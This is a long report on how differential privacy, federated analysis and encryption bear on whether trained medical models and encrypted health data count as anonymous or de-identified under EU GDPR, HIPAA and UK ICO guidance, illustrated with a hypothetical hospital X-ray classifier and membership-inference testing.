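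A French deployment used differential privacy but did not use encryption to hide each hospital's contribution from the coordinator. Ryffel, Créquit and colleagues compared the treatment of 149 lung cancer patients at three hospitals before and after the first wave of COVID-19 in *Federated Analysis With Differential Privacy in Oncology Research* (2025). Each hospital added noise to its results before sending them to a central server. They knew of no earlier study combining federated analysis with differential privacy on real-world patient data.

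The privacy guarantee was very weak. Values of ε near 1 made the results unusable, so the researchers chose ε = 5 for simple statistics and ε = 60 for each test comparing two averages. The ε values in their main comparison add up to about 155. Even at these values, the noise changed the p-value for a difference in treatment length from 0.09 to 0.051, close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also published the same statistics without noise to show its effect, so patients received no formal guarantee. Publishing them was reasonable for a feasibility study that already met French data protection rules without the noise, but the study doesn't show that the method works at an ε low enough to protect patients.

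Ryffel and colleagues mention that secure summation could reduce the noise, but leave it to future work. With three hospitals of equal size, it would reduce the noise's standard deviation by a factor of √3. The researchers could then have lowered ε from 60 to about 35 with similar accuracy, which is still far too high to protect anyone. More patients would help more, and the researchers estimate that the most demanding statistics need about a thousand patients per hospital instead of 50.

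The 2026 studies are closer to laboratory tests than to hospital deployments:

- Zhou and colleagues analysed two real groups of patients and volunteers in Singapore, on a local test network. They used encryption without differential privacy, arguing that noise reduces accuracy and, unlike cryptography, doesn't fully prevent leaks. That argument overlooks leaks from the decrypted results.
- Veeraragavan and colleagues, who work partly at the Cancer Registry of Norway, divided 60,000 synthetic breast cancer records among up to 500 simulated sites. Instead of adding noise, they publish only the survival curve and withhold the counts behind it. This blocks direct subtraction, but an exact curve can still give counts away. If a study has 48 patients and its curve first drops to 47/48, one patient has died. The sites also share their patients' survival times unencrypted at the start, to agree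 on a common timeline.
- Karatas, Ertug and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning Architecture*, combined homomorphic encryption with differential privacy, but tested the system on public datasets about heart disease, diabetes and bank marketing.

Demand for such systems may grow, since the European Health Data Space, an EU programme for sharing health data across borders, is testing a federated design, according to *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*. In the French study, the cryptography took less time than preparing the data and the network, which would be necessary with or without encryption. A doctor had to visit each hospital to make sure that all three recorded treatments in the same way, and the technical staff struggled to set up a secure network that met every hospital's rules.

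## When EU law treats a differentially private model as anonymous

Suppose the hospital network wants to publish its X-ray classifier. If the classifier counts as personal data, the network needs a legal basis for publishing it, and patients can ask the network to erase their data from it, which could mean retraining it. If the classifier is anonymous, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to it. Differential privacy can affect the finished classifier's legal status, but the GDPR still applies to the training because it uses patients' X-rays.

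### An IP address and some coded comments

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR's preamble, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the organisation holding the data, or anyone else, is reasonably likely to use to identify them. Deciding which means are reasonably likely involves considering cost, time and technology.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted very similar wording in an older law in *Breyer* (2016). Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected when federal government websites stored his IP address, the number that identified his internet connection during a visit. The government could not match the number to a name, but his internet provider could. The Court held that the address was personal data for the government if the government could legally obtain the provider's information, for example through the authorities after a cyberattack. A means of identifying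 someone does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

*EDPS v SRB* (2025) concerned the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks. The agency had asked the shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank for comments, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the agency should have told the commenters about Deloitte. The Court held that coded data can be anonymous for a recipient with no realistic way to identify the commenters, while remaining personal data for the agency that keeps the key. But the agency still had to tell the commenters about Deloitte, because that duty depended on whether the comments were personal data for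 the agency when it collected them.

The two judgments support probabilistic anonymity, the position that data is anonymous once identification is unlikely enough, even if still possible. They also make anonymity depend on who has the data. The same classifier could be anonymous for a clinic abroad and personal data for a neighbouring hospital that holds named films of the same patients.

### The 2014 verdict on differential privacy

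The Article 29 Working Party, a committee of the EU's national data protection regulators, took a stricter line in its Opinion 05/2014. For each anonymisation technique, it assessed whether three risks remained: singling out one person, linking records about the same person, and inferring facts about someone. For differential privacy, it answered "may not" to all three, meaning that the technique might remove the risk if the user applied it well. Differential privacy came out best, because every other technique in the table had at least one "yes".

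The regulators nevertheless warned against adding too little noise and against treating each query separately. They also pointed out that differential privacy leaves the original data untouched, so the results are personal data as long as an organisation keeps the originals and can use them to identify people in the results. Because hospitals have to keep medical records for years, on a strict reading of the opinion a hospital's classifier would remain personal data for that hospital, whatever the value of ε.

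The committee's successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), adopted a draft replacement on 7 July 2026. Under the draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), retaining the original data no longer prevents the processed data from being anonymous. Data can also be anonymous for the people who receive it but not for the hospital that produced it, in which case the hospital must still follow the GDPR for its own copy.

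### An insignificant likelihood for every patient

Under the draft, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant in reality, though it can be above zero. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from other people in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, so an attacker can identify a patient without learning their name.

The EDPB says that, depending on the case, a hospital may have to consider people such as dishonest employees, relatives, neighbours, investigative journalists, criminals and foreign intelligence agencies. The hospital should be wary of arguing that nobody would want to identify its patients, since motives are hard to prove and can change. It can generally assume that people will obey a legal ban on identification unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't. A contractual ban is weaker and can only complement technical measures,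 so a licence that forbids users of a public classifier from identifying patients would not make the classifier anonymous.

The likelihood has to be insignificant for every person in the dataset. Otherwise, the whole dataset counts as personal data unless the organisation handles the identifiable part separately. A hospital can't separate one patient's influence from a classifier's parameters, so one exposed patient could make the whole model count as personal data. Average results from membership attacks are therefore poor legal evidence. Against models trained without differential privacy, these attacks did little better than guessing on average but succeeded almost perfectly against a few patients.

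Differential privacy suits this requirement because its guarantee covers every patient, including those with the rarest findings. But δ has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of patients, which is the value many medical studies use. With 45,016 patients and δ set to one in a billion, even a method that published each patient's whole record with probability δ would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of exposing anyone.

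The EDPB's draft doesn't define "insignificant" numerically in its legal test, and it doesn't mention differential privacy in that test or in its discussion of inference. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft, confirms that the draft doesn't explain when to use the technique. A hospital whose model has a given ε therefore has to make its own case that the remaining risk is insignificant.

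### Isolation, linkage and inference

The draft contains three criteria for testing whether data is anonymous, based on the three risks in the 2014 opinion. One of these, record isolation, used to be called singling out, according to *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contains no unique combination of values that relates to one person. On a street with many people in black suits and many dogs, one person in a black suit with a dog may still be unique.
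- **No Linkage:** nobody can connect the data to another dataset about the same person. A table with sex, year of birth and part of a postcode could fail if another dataset has the same details.
- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from the data. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights and interests, relies on the data in question, and could not come from general knowledge or from information about the population at large.

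The EDPB gives the example of a bank whose anonymised loan records show that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay. The bank uses this pattern to classify a new customer as a bad risk. That classification is personal data, but it does not make the loan records personal data, because he was never in them. By the same reasoning, a pneumonia result for a new patient is personal data even if the classifier that produced it is anonymous.

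Organisations can apply the criteria in two ways. The simplified approach ignores differences between attackers, so it may lead a hospital to treat anonymous data as personal. The contextual approach considers what each realistic attacker has and could obtain. A hospital can start with the simplified approach and switch to the contextual one if it finds a possible attack.

Data that fails a criterion needs further analysis and is not automatically treated as personal. The EDPB is less clear about data that passes all three, writing in one place that it can be "safely considered anonymous" and in another only that it "may be regarded as anonymous". The difference matters to a hospital that wants to rely on the criteria as a defence if a regulator later disagrees that its data is anonymous.

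### Comparing results with and without one patient

To decide whether a conclusion about a patient relies on her data, the hospital should ideally trace how someone could reach that conclusion. Neural networks are usually too opaque for that, so the EDPB suggests comparing two versions of the result, one made from all the data and one without her records.

A footnote sets out the reasoning in symbols. D is the original data, D′ is the same data without anything about John Smith, and A is the process that produces the released result. If someone uses A(D) to predict something about Smith, and the prediction works the same way with A(D′), it cannot come from Smith's data, because D′ doesn't contain any.

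Differential privacy compares the same two results, with A as the training method. Suppose an attacker's method would conclude "this woman has HIV" from 5% of the classifiers that training without her films could produce. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, it would reach that conclusion from at most 13.6% of the classifiers trained with her films. With ε = 8, the limit rises to 99.97%. The footnote requires the prediction to work "in the same way" with both results, whereas ε limits how far the two may differ.

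Two other footnotes refer to a person's "prior belief" and "posterior belief", statisticians' terms for what someone believes before and after seeing data. A conclusion counts against the data's anonymity only if the posterior belief differs significantly from the prior belief. Differential privacy limits this change, but the EDPB does not define "significantly".

The comparison is hard to make by experiment. Training involves random choices, so two classifiers would differ even if both had used the woman's films. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 13.6%, the hospital would need to train roughly 175 classifiers with her films and 175 without. It could test all its patients together by training a few hundred models on random halves of the data, as Knolle and colleagues did, but that would measure the training method, not the particular classifier the hospital wants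 to publish. The proof behind differential privacy covers every patient without retraining, provided the software is correct.

The hospital should make the comparison per patient rather than per film, because the EDPB defines a record as all the values, including images, that are known to relate to the same person. The version without the woman should therefore leave out all her films. Most medical imaging studies report ε per film, which is not the legally relevant number for a patient with several films.

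### Realistic attackers and worst cases

Differential privacy holds against an attacker who knows everyone else's data and has unlimited computing power. Under the GDPR, a hospital has to consider only the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use to identify a patient. A model with a large ε, or one trained without differential privacy, can therefore be anonymous if realistic attacks fail against every patient.

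The hospital would have to support such a claim with attack tests, which can become outdated. The EDPB expects identification to become more likely as techniques improve and more data becomes available, and data that was once anonymous can become personal again. It says most known techniques already run on ordinary computers and AI agents will probably make them cheaper. The guarantee of differential privacy, by contrast, does not weaken when someone invents a better attack.

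The legal test also covers fewer effects than differential privacy does. Differential privacy has to limit a change in a classifier's confidence from 78% to 79% on a woman's film, even if nobody could use that change to treat her differently. For the EDPB, an attack counts only if it gives a sufficiently accurate answer with sufficiently high confidence. In its example, someone tries to infer the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation. The method works for only one employee, and the attacker can't tell which, so it does not breach the No Inference criterion.

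A hospital with a small ε could still fail the legal test. Differential privacy treats what a model reveals about a group as general knowledge, however small the group, but the EDPB's exception for information about the population at large applies only to large groups. Suppose the training data includes four members of a family with a rare inherited disease. A classifier trained without one of them could still support a guess about her from the other three's data. Under the definition of differential privacy, that guess does not come from her data. A regulator might decide that four relatives are not a "population at large" and that the classifier reveals something about each of them.

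### What regulators expect from an AI model

The EDPB had already addressed AI models in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. It rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous because it contains only parameters. For a model to be anonymous, the likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model itself must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that somebody could obtain such data by querying it, even by accident.

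The opinion lists evidence that regulators can consider, including how the developer chose and reduced the training data, whether training used privacy techniques such as differential privacy, how well the model resists attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction, and what the developer documented. The Board therefore recognises differential privacy as evidence of anonymity, but it does not say that any particular ε is enough or that a developer who uses differential privacy can skip the attack tests.

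Regulators may expect more evidence of anonymity for a model that anyone can download than for one that only a hospital's staff can use. Under the opinion, unlawful training does not make later use of a model unlawful if the model is anonymous and using it involves no other personal data. The developer can still face a penalty for the training.

### The X-ray classifier

The classifier's parameters contain no separate entry for any patient, so it probably meets the No Record Isolation criterion. The EDPB applies No Linkage mainly to data with separate records, and it discusses attacks on AI models under No Inference. Whether the classifier counts as anonymous therefore depends mostly on what someone could infer from it.

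In one of the EDPB's examples of membership inference, someone analyses a supposedly anonymous dataset made from the members of a rowing club and works out that Alex was in the original data, and so belongs to the club. Hospital attendance surely deserves the same protection. If a classifier was trained only on lung cancer patients, learning that someone was in its training data would reveal their diagnosis.

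Suppose the hospital network publishes the classifier without differential privacy. An attacker can download it but also needs the patient's film and, for the most accurate attacks, reference models trained on the same hospital's data. The hospital could argue that nobody outside has such data, but this argument fails if it has released some of its films for research, because anyone who obtains those can train reference models.

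How sure the attacker can be of a particular answer also matters. With only one downloaded reference model, an attacker would find it hard to tell a reliable answer from a lucky guess, much as in the salary example. With many reference models, the attacker can check whether models trained with a film ever give it confidence scores similar to those from models trained without it. For the most exposed patients they almost never do, so the attacker would know the answer is reliable. One such patient could be enough for the classifier not to count as anonymous.

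Suppose the network trains the classifier with ε = 1 for each patient and a δ of one in a billion. An attacker who was 10% sure that a woman was in the training data can become at most 23% sure, which is a weak basis for treating her differently. This limit applies even to an attacker who has the rest of the training set, so the network does not need to list everyone who might hold a film.

The same attacker could become 99.7% sure at ε = 8. At that level, the guarantee proves almost nothing about whether the model meets the legal test, although the noise may still defeat every attack that people try in practice. The verdicts in the table follow from the EDPB's wording, and a regulator could disagree with them.

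| X-ray model | No Record Isolation | No Linkage | No Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator that copies training films | Fails | Fails if someone has another film of the patient | Fails |
| Classifier without differential privacy | Probably passes | Probably passes | Fails if a realistic attacker can reliably expose one patient |
| Classifier with ε = 8 per patient | Probably passes | Probably passes | Depends on attack tests |
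| Classifier with ε = 1 per patient and a tiny δ | Passes | Passes | Probably passes |

If the network keeps the classifier on its own server and lets outsiders submit films, it can limit the number of queries and round the answers. These controls support a claim of anonymity under the contextual approach but are not enough alone. If a company runs the classifier on the hospital's instructions, the data's status for the company depends on the hospital's ability to identify patients. This also matters for encrypted services.

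The network should also tell patients that it will use their films to produce an anonymous model, and it should not call the model anonymous if somebody could still identify them. It should keep records of how it tested the model. For differential privacy, these would sensibly include ε, δ, the protected unit and the accounting method.

### Taking a model out of the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space regulation came into force in March 2025, and most of its rules on research apply from March 2029. Researchers will ask a national health data access body for permission to use records, then work on them in a secure computing environment. They may download only non-personal data from that environment, and their published results must contain only anonymous data.

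A researcher who trains an X-ray classifier in this environment will want to take the parameters out, and the access body then has to decide whether they are anonymous. A reviewer can check a table for small counts, but can't tell whether 49.5 million parameters are anonymous by inspecting them. An ε for each patient would give the reviewer a number to assess, as long as the access body can also check the code that produced it. The regulation does not set a maximum ε.

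The regulation also bans researchers from trying to identify patients in the data they receive. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating text from June, cites this ban as an example of a legal prohibition that can make identification unlikely. The ban is useful while the data stays with researchers who have a permit, but it gives less protection once they publish a classifier, because most people who download it will never have had a permit.

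Several research groups may train models on the same patients. The EDPB warns that attackers can often infer more by combining several results from the same data. If ten groups each publish a classifier with ε = 1 per patient, a patient in all ten datasets has a total ε of 10 by simple addition. A national access body would be well placed to track this total, since it approves the projects.

According to the regulation's recitals, some risk remains even with the best anonymisation, particularly for people with rare diseases. Private training also loses the most accuracy for these patients, so an access body that requires a small ε could protect their privacy but make the models less useful to them.

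### Objections from both sides

Law firms find parts of the draft demanding. Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom?* (2026) supports the recognition that data can be anonymous for a recipient who can't identify anyone, but finds the draft less helpful for companies that process data on another organisation's behalf. It also says organisations will need more evidence to rely on a legal ban or on a recipient's lack of interest in identifying people. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) describes the Board's approach as cautious, though more structured and practical than before.

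The objection about evidence has some merit for hospitals. A small hospital may struggle to assess what relatives, criminals and foreign agencies could each do with its model. Differential privacy with a small ε would reduce this work, because the same guarantee holds against all of them, but it would also make the model less accurate.

People who want stricter rules have focused their criticism on the idea that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. *Context Is Not a Loophole* (2026), a commentary that defends this idea, calls much of civil society's response to the *SRB* judgment "politically understandable, but legally poor". It argues that if anonymisation becomes too unattractive, organisations will keep processing personal data under more complicated and less transparent arrangements.

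A dispute over Google's search data gives the strict side a better argument. EU competition rules require Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the EDPB accepted anonymisation backed by contracts for click data that it called highly unique. In the lawyer's view, this conflicts with the EDPB's own guidance. In the letter, the EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), stresses that the comments are highly contextual and that the same measures might not be enough in other cases. A hospital would be unwise to treat the letter as a precedent, but the dispute shows that a standard with no numerical threshold leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

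The draft has another weakness concerning genetic data. In one of its examples, a research institute holds a table of patients' diagnoses. The institute leaves people who know the patients personally out of its analysis because it judges them very unlikely to receive the table after a leak. Chatzitheodorou (2026), in *It's all 'relative'*, objects that someone else could still identify a patient by comparing the data with a relative's DNA, such as a cousin's genetic profile. She suggests that the final guidelines could show how to assess this possibility.

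The EDPB accepted comments on the new guidelines until 30 October 2026 and had not issued a final version by early December. Organisations that assessed their data under the 2014 opinion before the guidelines came out do not have to repeat the assessment, although the Board recommends checking the risk from time to time.

### The Digital Omnibus

The legal definition of personal data has been under negotiation since November 2025, when the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to identify the person, even if another organisation could identify them. The Commission would also have set technical criteria for deciding when data whose identifiers have been replaced is no longer personal for some organisations.

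The EDPB and the EDPS opposed both changes in February 2026. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they argued that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They also objected to letting the Commission decide what falls outside data protection law. The Council, which represents the member states, removed the new definition from its draft. EDRi, a digital rights network, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

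The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position keeps the GDPR's existing definition and adds standards for replacing identifiers. Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin once it adopts its own position, which it had not done by early December. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In March, EU leaders had asked for agreement by the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely.

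The Commission's definition would make little difference to a classifier that anyone can download, because some of those people may have the means to identify patients. It would matter more for a classifier that a hospital shares with one company, because the company could treat the classifier as anonymous without considering what anyone else might do with it.

The Council's draft of June 2026 could have a more direct effect on differential privacy. It would require the EDPB, after a public consultation, to issue an opinion that assesses the available anonymisation techniques and sets criteria for using them effectively. The Board could use that opinion to state what evidence it expects from a hospital that relies on ε.

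## How US and UK rules judge the risk of identification

In the United States, the hospital network could publish its X-ray classifier without asking its patients if the classifier counts as de-identified under the Privacy Rule of HIPAA, the 1996 Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. The rule covers hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle health information for them, and it doesn't restrict the use or disclosure of de-identified information.

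eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, the current text of the regulation, gives hospitals two routes. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier. Under expert determination, a qualified person finds that the risk of identification is very small.

### Removing 18 identifiers

The Safe Harbor list includes names, telephone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, fingerprints and full-face photographs. The hospital must also reduce dates to the year, group all ages over 89 together, and shorten postal (ZIP) codes to their first three digits. If 20,000 people or fewer live in the area those digits cover, the hospital must replace them with 000. The last item on the list is any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

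These rules suit tables. Suppose one row describes a woman born on 3 May 1961 who lives in ZIP code 02139 and entered hospital with pneumonia on 14 February 2025. Under the rules, the row would describe a woman born in 1961 who lives where ZIP codes begin with 021 and had pneumonia in 2025. The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) cites estimates that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together are unique for more than half of US residents, while year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code are unique for about 0.04%. In a population of 330 million, that is still about 130,000 people, and a rare diagnosis in the same row would single out more. The department acknowledges that the remaining risk is not zero.

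The list is much less useful for a trained model. The classifier's parameters have no column of names or dates to delete, so almost any classifier would seem to pass. An image generator that copies its training X-rays might also pass, as long as the X-rays have no writing on them. A regulator could count a patient's ribs and heart as a "unique identifying characteristic", but Safe Harbor would then exclude most X-rays, with or without a model. The list is easier to apply to language models. HHS expects hospitals to remove identifiers from free text as well as from tables, so a model that outputs a patient's name from a discharge letter would disclose a listed identifier.

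Safe Harbor's second condition is that the hospital has no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from the remaining information. HHS defines this as "clear and direct knowledge", and reading studies of re-identification isn't enough to give a hospital such knowledge. A hospital that never tests its classifier is therefore unlikely to acquire it, while one whose own tests reliably expose a patient may no longer be able to use Safe Harbor. This makes the condition a poor way to judge a model, because it gives hospitals a reason not to test.

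### What an expert has to show

The expert must find that there is only a very small risk that an "anticipated recipient" could identify a patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert doesn't need a particular academic degree. The expert must document the methods and results, and the hospital must show them on request to HHS's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule.

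HHS states that there is "no explicit numerical level of identification risk" that always counts as very small. It also sets no universal k for k-anonymity. HHS reasons that the same data can be safe with one recipient and risky with another, so the expert has to set the level for each case.

HHS suggests that experts consider three properties of each piece of information: how stable it is, who could find it next to a name, and how well it distinguishes one patient from others. A blood sugar reading varies and is rarely available outside the clinic, so it carries less risk than a date of birth, which never changes and appears in public registers. The risk also depends on the price of those registers. When HHS wrote its guidance, a voter register was free in North Carolina but cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same table of patient data could be riskier in North Carolina.

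An X-ray is stable and distinctive, but few people outside a hospital have one with the patient's name attached. An expert could therefore reasonably approve giving a classifier to a company that has no X-rays of the patients and has agreed not to seek any. If the network puts the classifier on a public website, the anticipated recipients include anyone who might download it, and the test becomes almost as broad as the EU's. HHS also expects the expert to look for the most vulnerable record, so a good average result in a membership test would not be enough.

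### What ε adds to the expert's case

Suppose the training data covers 50,000 of a city's million adults, and a recipient knows nothing about a particular woman except that she lives there. The recipient starts out 5% sure that her films are in the data. If the network trained the classifier with ε = 1 per patient and a negligible δ, the recipient can become at most 12.5% sure, even with a named copy of her films and everyone else's records. The limit is 5.5% with ε = 0.1 and 99.4% with ε = 8.

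The expert still has to decide whether 12.5% meets the standard. It is not a very small probability, but the recipient would have put it at 5% without the classifier. The rule concerns the risk that someone could use the released information to identify a patient, so it seems fairer to count only the increase of 7.5 percentage points. The expert also has to decide whether confirming that a woman was in the training data identifies her at all, since the recipient needed her named film to try. If the classifier was trained only on lung cancer patients, the expert should assume that confirming this does identify her.

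Other parts of the expert's work become easier, because the limit holds whatever other information a recipient has or later obtains. The expert doesn't need to find every register that a recipient might combine with the classifier, and has less reason to certify the classifier only for a limited time, as HHS says some experts do.

New releases weaken the guarantee. HHS requires experts to make sure that a recipient can't combine several versions of the same data to identify someone, and they can use the composition rule to calculate the effect. If the network publishes an updated classifier every three months, each with ε = 0.5, a patient whose films were used to train every version has a total ε of 6 after three years by simple addition.

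The documentation can start from *We Need a Standard* (2025), which used experts' views to identify nine kinds of information that should accompany a claim of differential privacy. The table shows eight of them for the X-ray classifier and omits the ninth, which covers any other parameters.

| Information | What the expert could record |
|---|---|
| Privacy parameters | ε = 1 and δ of one in a billion, for the whole training run |
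| Unit of privacy | All the films of one patient |
| Mechanism | DP-SGD, with the software version and privacy accountant |
| Algorithm settings | Clipping length, noise multiplier, batch sampling and number of steps |
| Deployment model | The hospital trains the classifier and releases only the parameters |
| Interpretation | A recipient's belief can rise from 5% to at most 12.5% |
| Attack tests | Results for the most exposed patients, with their uncertainty |
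| Usefulness | Accuracy with and without privacy, including for rare findings |

Usefulness matters for deciding whether to release the classifier, but HHS says it does not determine whether data is de-identified. An expert therefore can't approve ε = 8 on the grounds that the classifier would miss too many cases of pneumonia at ε = 1.

*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that organisations may use the label "differential privacy" to imply a guarantee that a large ε doesn't provide. It also questions whether any ε above zero has a clear privacy interpretation. That goes too far, because a rise from 5% to at most 12.5% is clear, but nobody has agreed how large a rise is acceptable.

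### NIST's warnings about differential privacy claims

NIST's SP 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, is the closest thing US experts have to an official manual on differential privacy. Near and Darais (2023) wrote the draft, and NIST published the final version in March 2025 after revising it to make the wording more precise. The guidelines are meant to help buyers judge privacy claims, and NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that re-identification will be impossible.

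The draft arranges the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, with ε at the top and the unit of privacy below it. Below these are the correctness of the software, the security of the data and the way the organisation collected it. Each part depends on those beneath it. For example, if a thief copies the original X-rays, the classifier's differential privacy guarantee no longer protects the patients, whatever its ε.

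Near and Darais consider the unit of privacy more important than ε in many ways, and recommend protecting everything a person contributes. They warn particularly about limits that reset each day or month. A hospital that protected each day's scans separately would hide one visit but not a course of weekly scans, which might reveal cancer treatment. Apple's system for learning new words from people's typing has a daily limit of ε = 16 per user, according to the blog *Ted is writing things*. By simple addition, that comes to 480 for someone who contributes daily for 30 days.

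Near and Darais report a consensus that a privacy budget (ε) of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values up to 20. The higher values may protect people meaningfully in some cases, but experiments have shown that they don't always do so. Near and Darais describe the choice of ε as an open research question.

They also show how the choice of δ can make a guarantee look stronger than it is. Some forms of differential privacy use other parameters, which developers convert to ε and δ when they report their results. In one example, the same guarantee can be reported as ε = 1.45 with δ = 0.01 or as ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. An expert who compares two products should therefore convert both guarantees to the same δ and ask for the original parameters to check the conversion.

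Differential privacy also does not protect exact statistics that an organisation publishes alongside a private result. If the network releases a private classifier and the exact number of training patients with each diagnosis at each hospital, the noise in the classifier does not protect those counts, so the expert has to assess them separately.

HIPAA's Privacy Rule recognises only Safe Harbor and expert determination, so following NIST's SP 800-226 doesn't make a classifier de-identified, though an expert may cite that guidance in support of a finding. Near and Darais call their draft a first step towards standards for certifying differentially private systems. The HHS guidance isn't binding either, since HHS attaches a disclaimer that documents in its guidance database generally "lack the force and effect of law". A hospital that follows both documents carefully would have a good defence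 if the Office for Civil Rights investigated, but it wouldn't be immune.

### The UK's motivated intruder

The UK kept the GDPR's definition of personal data when it left the EU, but its courts don't have to follow the EU court's 2025 judgment in *SRB*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published anonymisation guidance in March 2025. Under this guidance, data can be anonymous even if some risk of identification remains, provided that risk is sufficiently remote. As in the EU, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation but not for another.

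The ICO recommends checking the risk of identification with a motivated intruder test. The intruder is a reasonably competent person who has no prior knowledge of the people in the data but wants to identify one of them. They can search the internet, libraries and public records, and ask people who might know more. In its 2012 code of practice, the ICO did not assume that the intruder had specialist skills such as hacking, or would commit a crime such as burglary.

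An intruder of this kind would struggle to attack the X-ray classifier, mainly because a membership attack requires the patient's film. But a former partner or a relative might have a copy, and Knolle and colleagues showed that the attack may need little equipment. A hospital should therefore also test what someone could do with a named patient's film and help from an AI system that writes code.

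A failed attack doesn't prove much unless the hospital knows what its test could have detected. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that wrongly flags one in every 1,000 records that were not used in training. If a hospital tries it on 1,000 training records, it should expect about one flag by chance, and it needs at least four for the result to differ clearly from chance. If the attack catches only half of the exposed patients, about a dozen of the 1,000 must be exposed for the test to reliably detect the problem. If it catches a tenth, nearly 70 must be exposed. The legal tests concern every patient, so a test that could miss dozens of exposed people provides only weak evidence of anonymity.

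Averages can also hide the risk to individual records. Brännvall and colleagues cite a case in which an attack identified 4% of all training records but found the most exposed record 99.9% of the time. They want organisations to validate their tests on cases where the answer is known. For example, a hospital could add very unusual artificial films to the training data and check whether the attack finds them. If it doesn't, its failure to find real patients is weak evidence that they are safe. Another NIST publication, SP 800-188, includes a similar requirement for US government agencies to document that they validated their re-identification tests, but Brännvall and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain how.

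A test with artificial films can also reveal faulty privacy software if the attack succeeds more often than the stated ε allows. It can't prove that the software is correct, as Brännvall and colleagues note in the final version of SP 800-226. The mathematical guarantee sets an upper bound on what the classifier leaks, and a successful attack shows a lower bound. A larger ε allows a wider gap between the two and makes the hospital's case depend more on its tests.

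The ICO's 2023 guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies accepts that differential privacy can make information anonymous if the organisation adds enough noise, but warns that a badly configured system can leak personal information through repeated queries. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set values for the privacy parameters, so a UK hospital has to justify its own choice of ε, as a US expert does.

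| Rule | Legal standard | Whose capabilities count | Number given |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Safe Harbor | 18 kinds of identifier removed, and no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient | Nobody's in general, only what the hospital actually knows | 20,000 people for a three-digit ZIP area, but no level of risk |
| HIPAA expert determination | Very small risk of identification | The anticipated recipient's | No |
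| UK GDPR and ICO guidance | Sufficiently remote likelihood of identification | Those of anyone reasonably likely to try, tested with a motivated intruder | No |
| EU GDPR and draft EDPB guidelines | Insignificant likelihood of identification for every person | Those of anyone reasonably likely to gain access to the data | No |

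## Whether encrypted health data stay regulated, and how long they stay secret

Suppose the hospital network keeps its X-ray classifier on a cloud company's server. It encrypts each new film homomorphically, sends the ciphertext and keeps the key. The company can't read the films, but under both EU and US law it usually still holds personal data.

### A company that works for the hospital

The EDPB's draft guidelines say that encryption can support anonymisation by limiting who can read the data, but distinguish the two because encryption is reversible by design. The hospital has the key, so an encrypted film is still personal data for the hospital.

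Whether the films are personal data for the company depends on whose purposes it serves. If it runs the classifier on the hospital's behalf, the draft applies the hospital's perspective, so the films are personal data for the company too. The company is then a processor, the GDPR's term for an organisation that handles personal data on another's behalf. The EDPB reasons that hospitals could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing. The draft makes no exception for a processor that can't read the data it holds.

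The company therefore needs a contract with the hospital. It must also keep records of its work, secure the ciphertexts, tell the hospital about any breach and follow the rules on sending personal data outside the EU.

### An independent institute without the key

The EDPB treats an organisation that pursues its own purposes differently. In one of its examples, a hospital sends an independent research institute excerpts from patient records that don't identify anyone by themselves. The institute decides what to do with the data, which will never return to the hospital. As in *SRB*, whether the data is personal for the institute depends on the institute's own ability to identify the patients.

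If the institute receives encrypted genomes instead, it can compare them and calculate statistics, but every result is a ciphertext that it needs the hospital to decrypt. That reliance weakens its claim that the genomes are anonymous, because under the draft a person can be identifiable through methods that somebody else controls. The EDPB gives decryption as an example. If the hospital would decrypt whatever the institute sends back, the institute has a realistic way to read one patient's genome.

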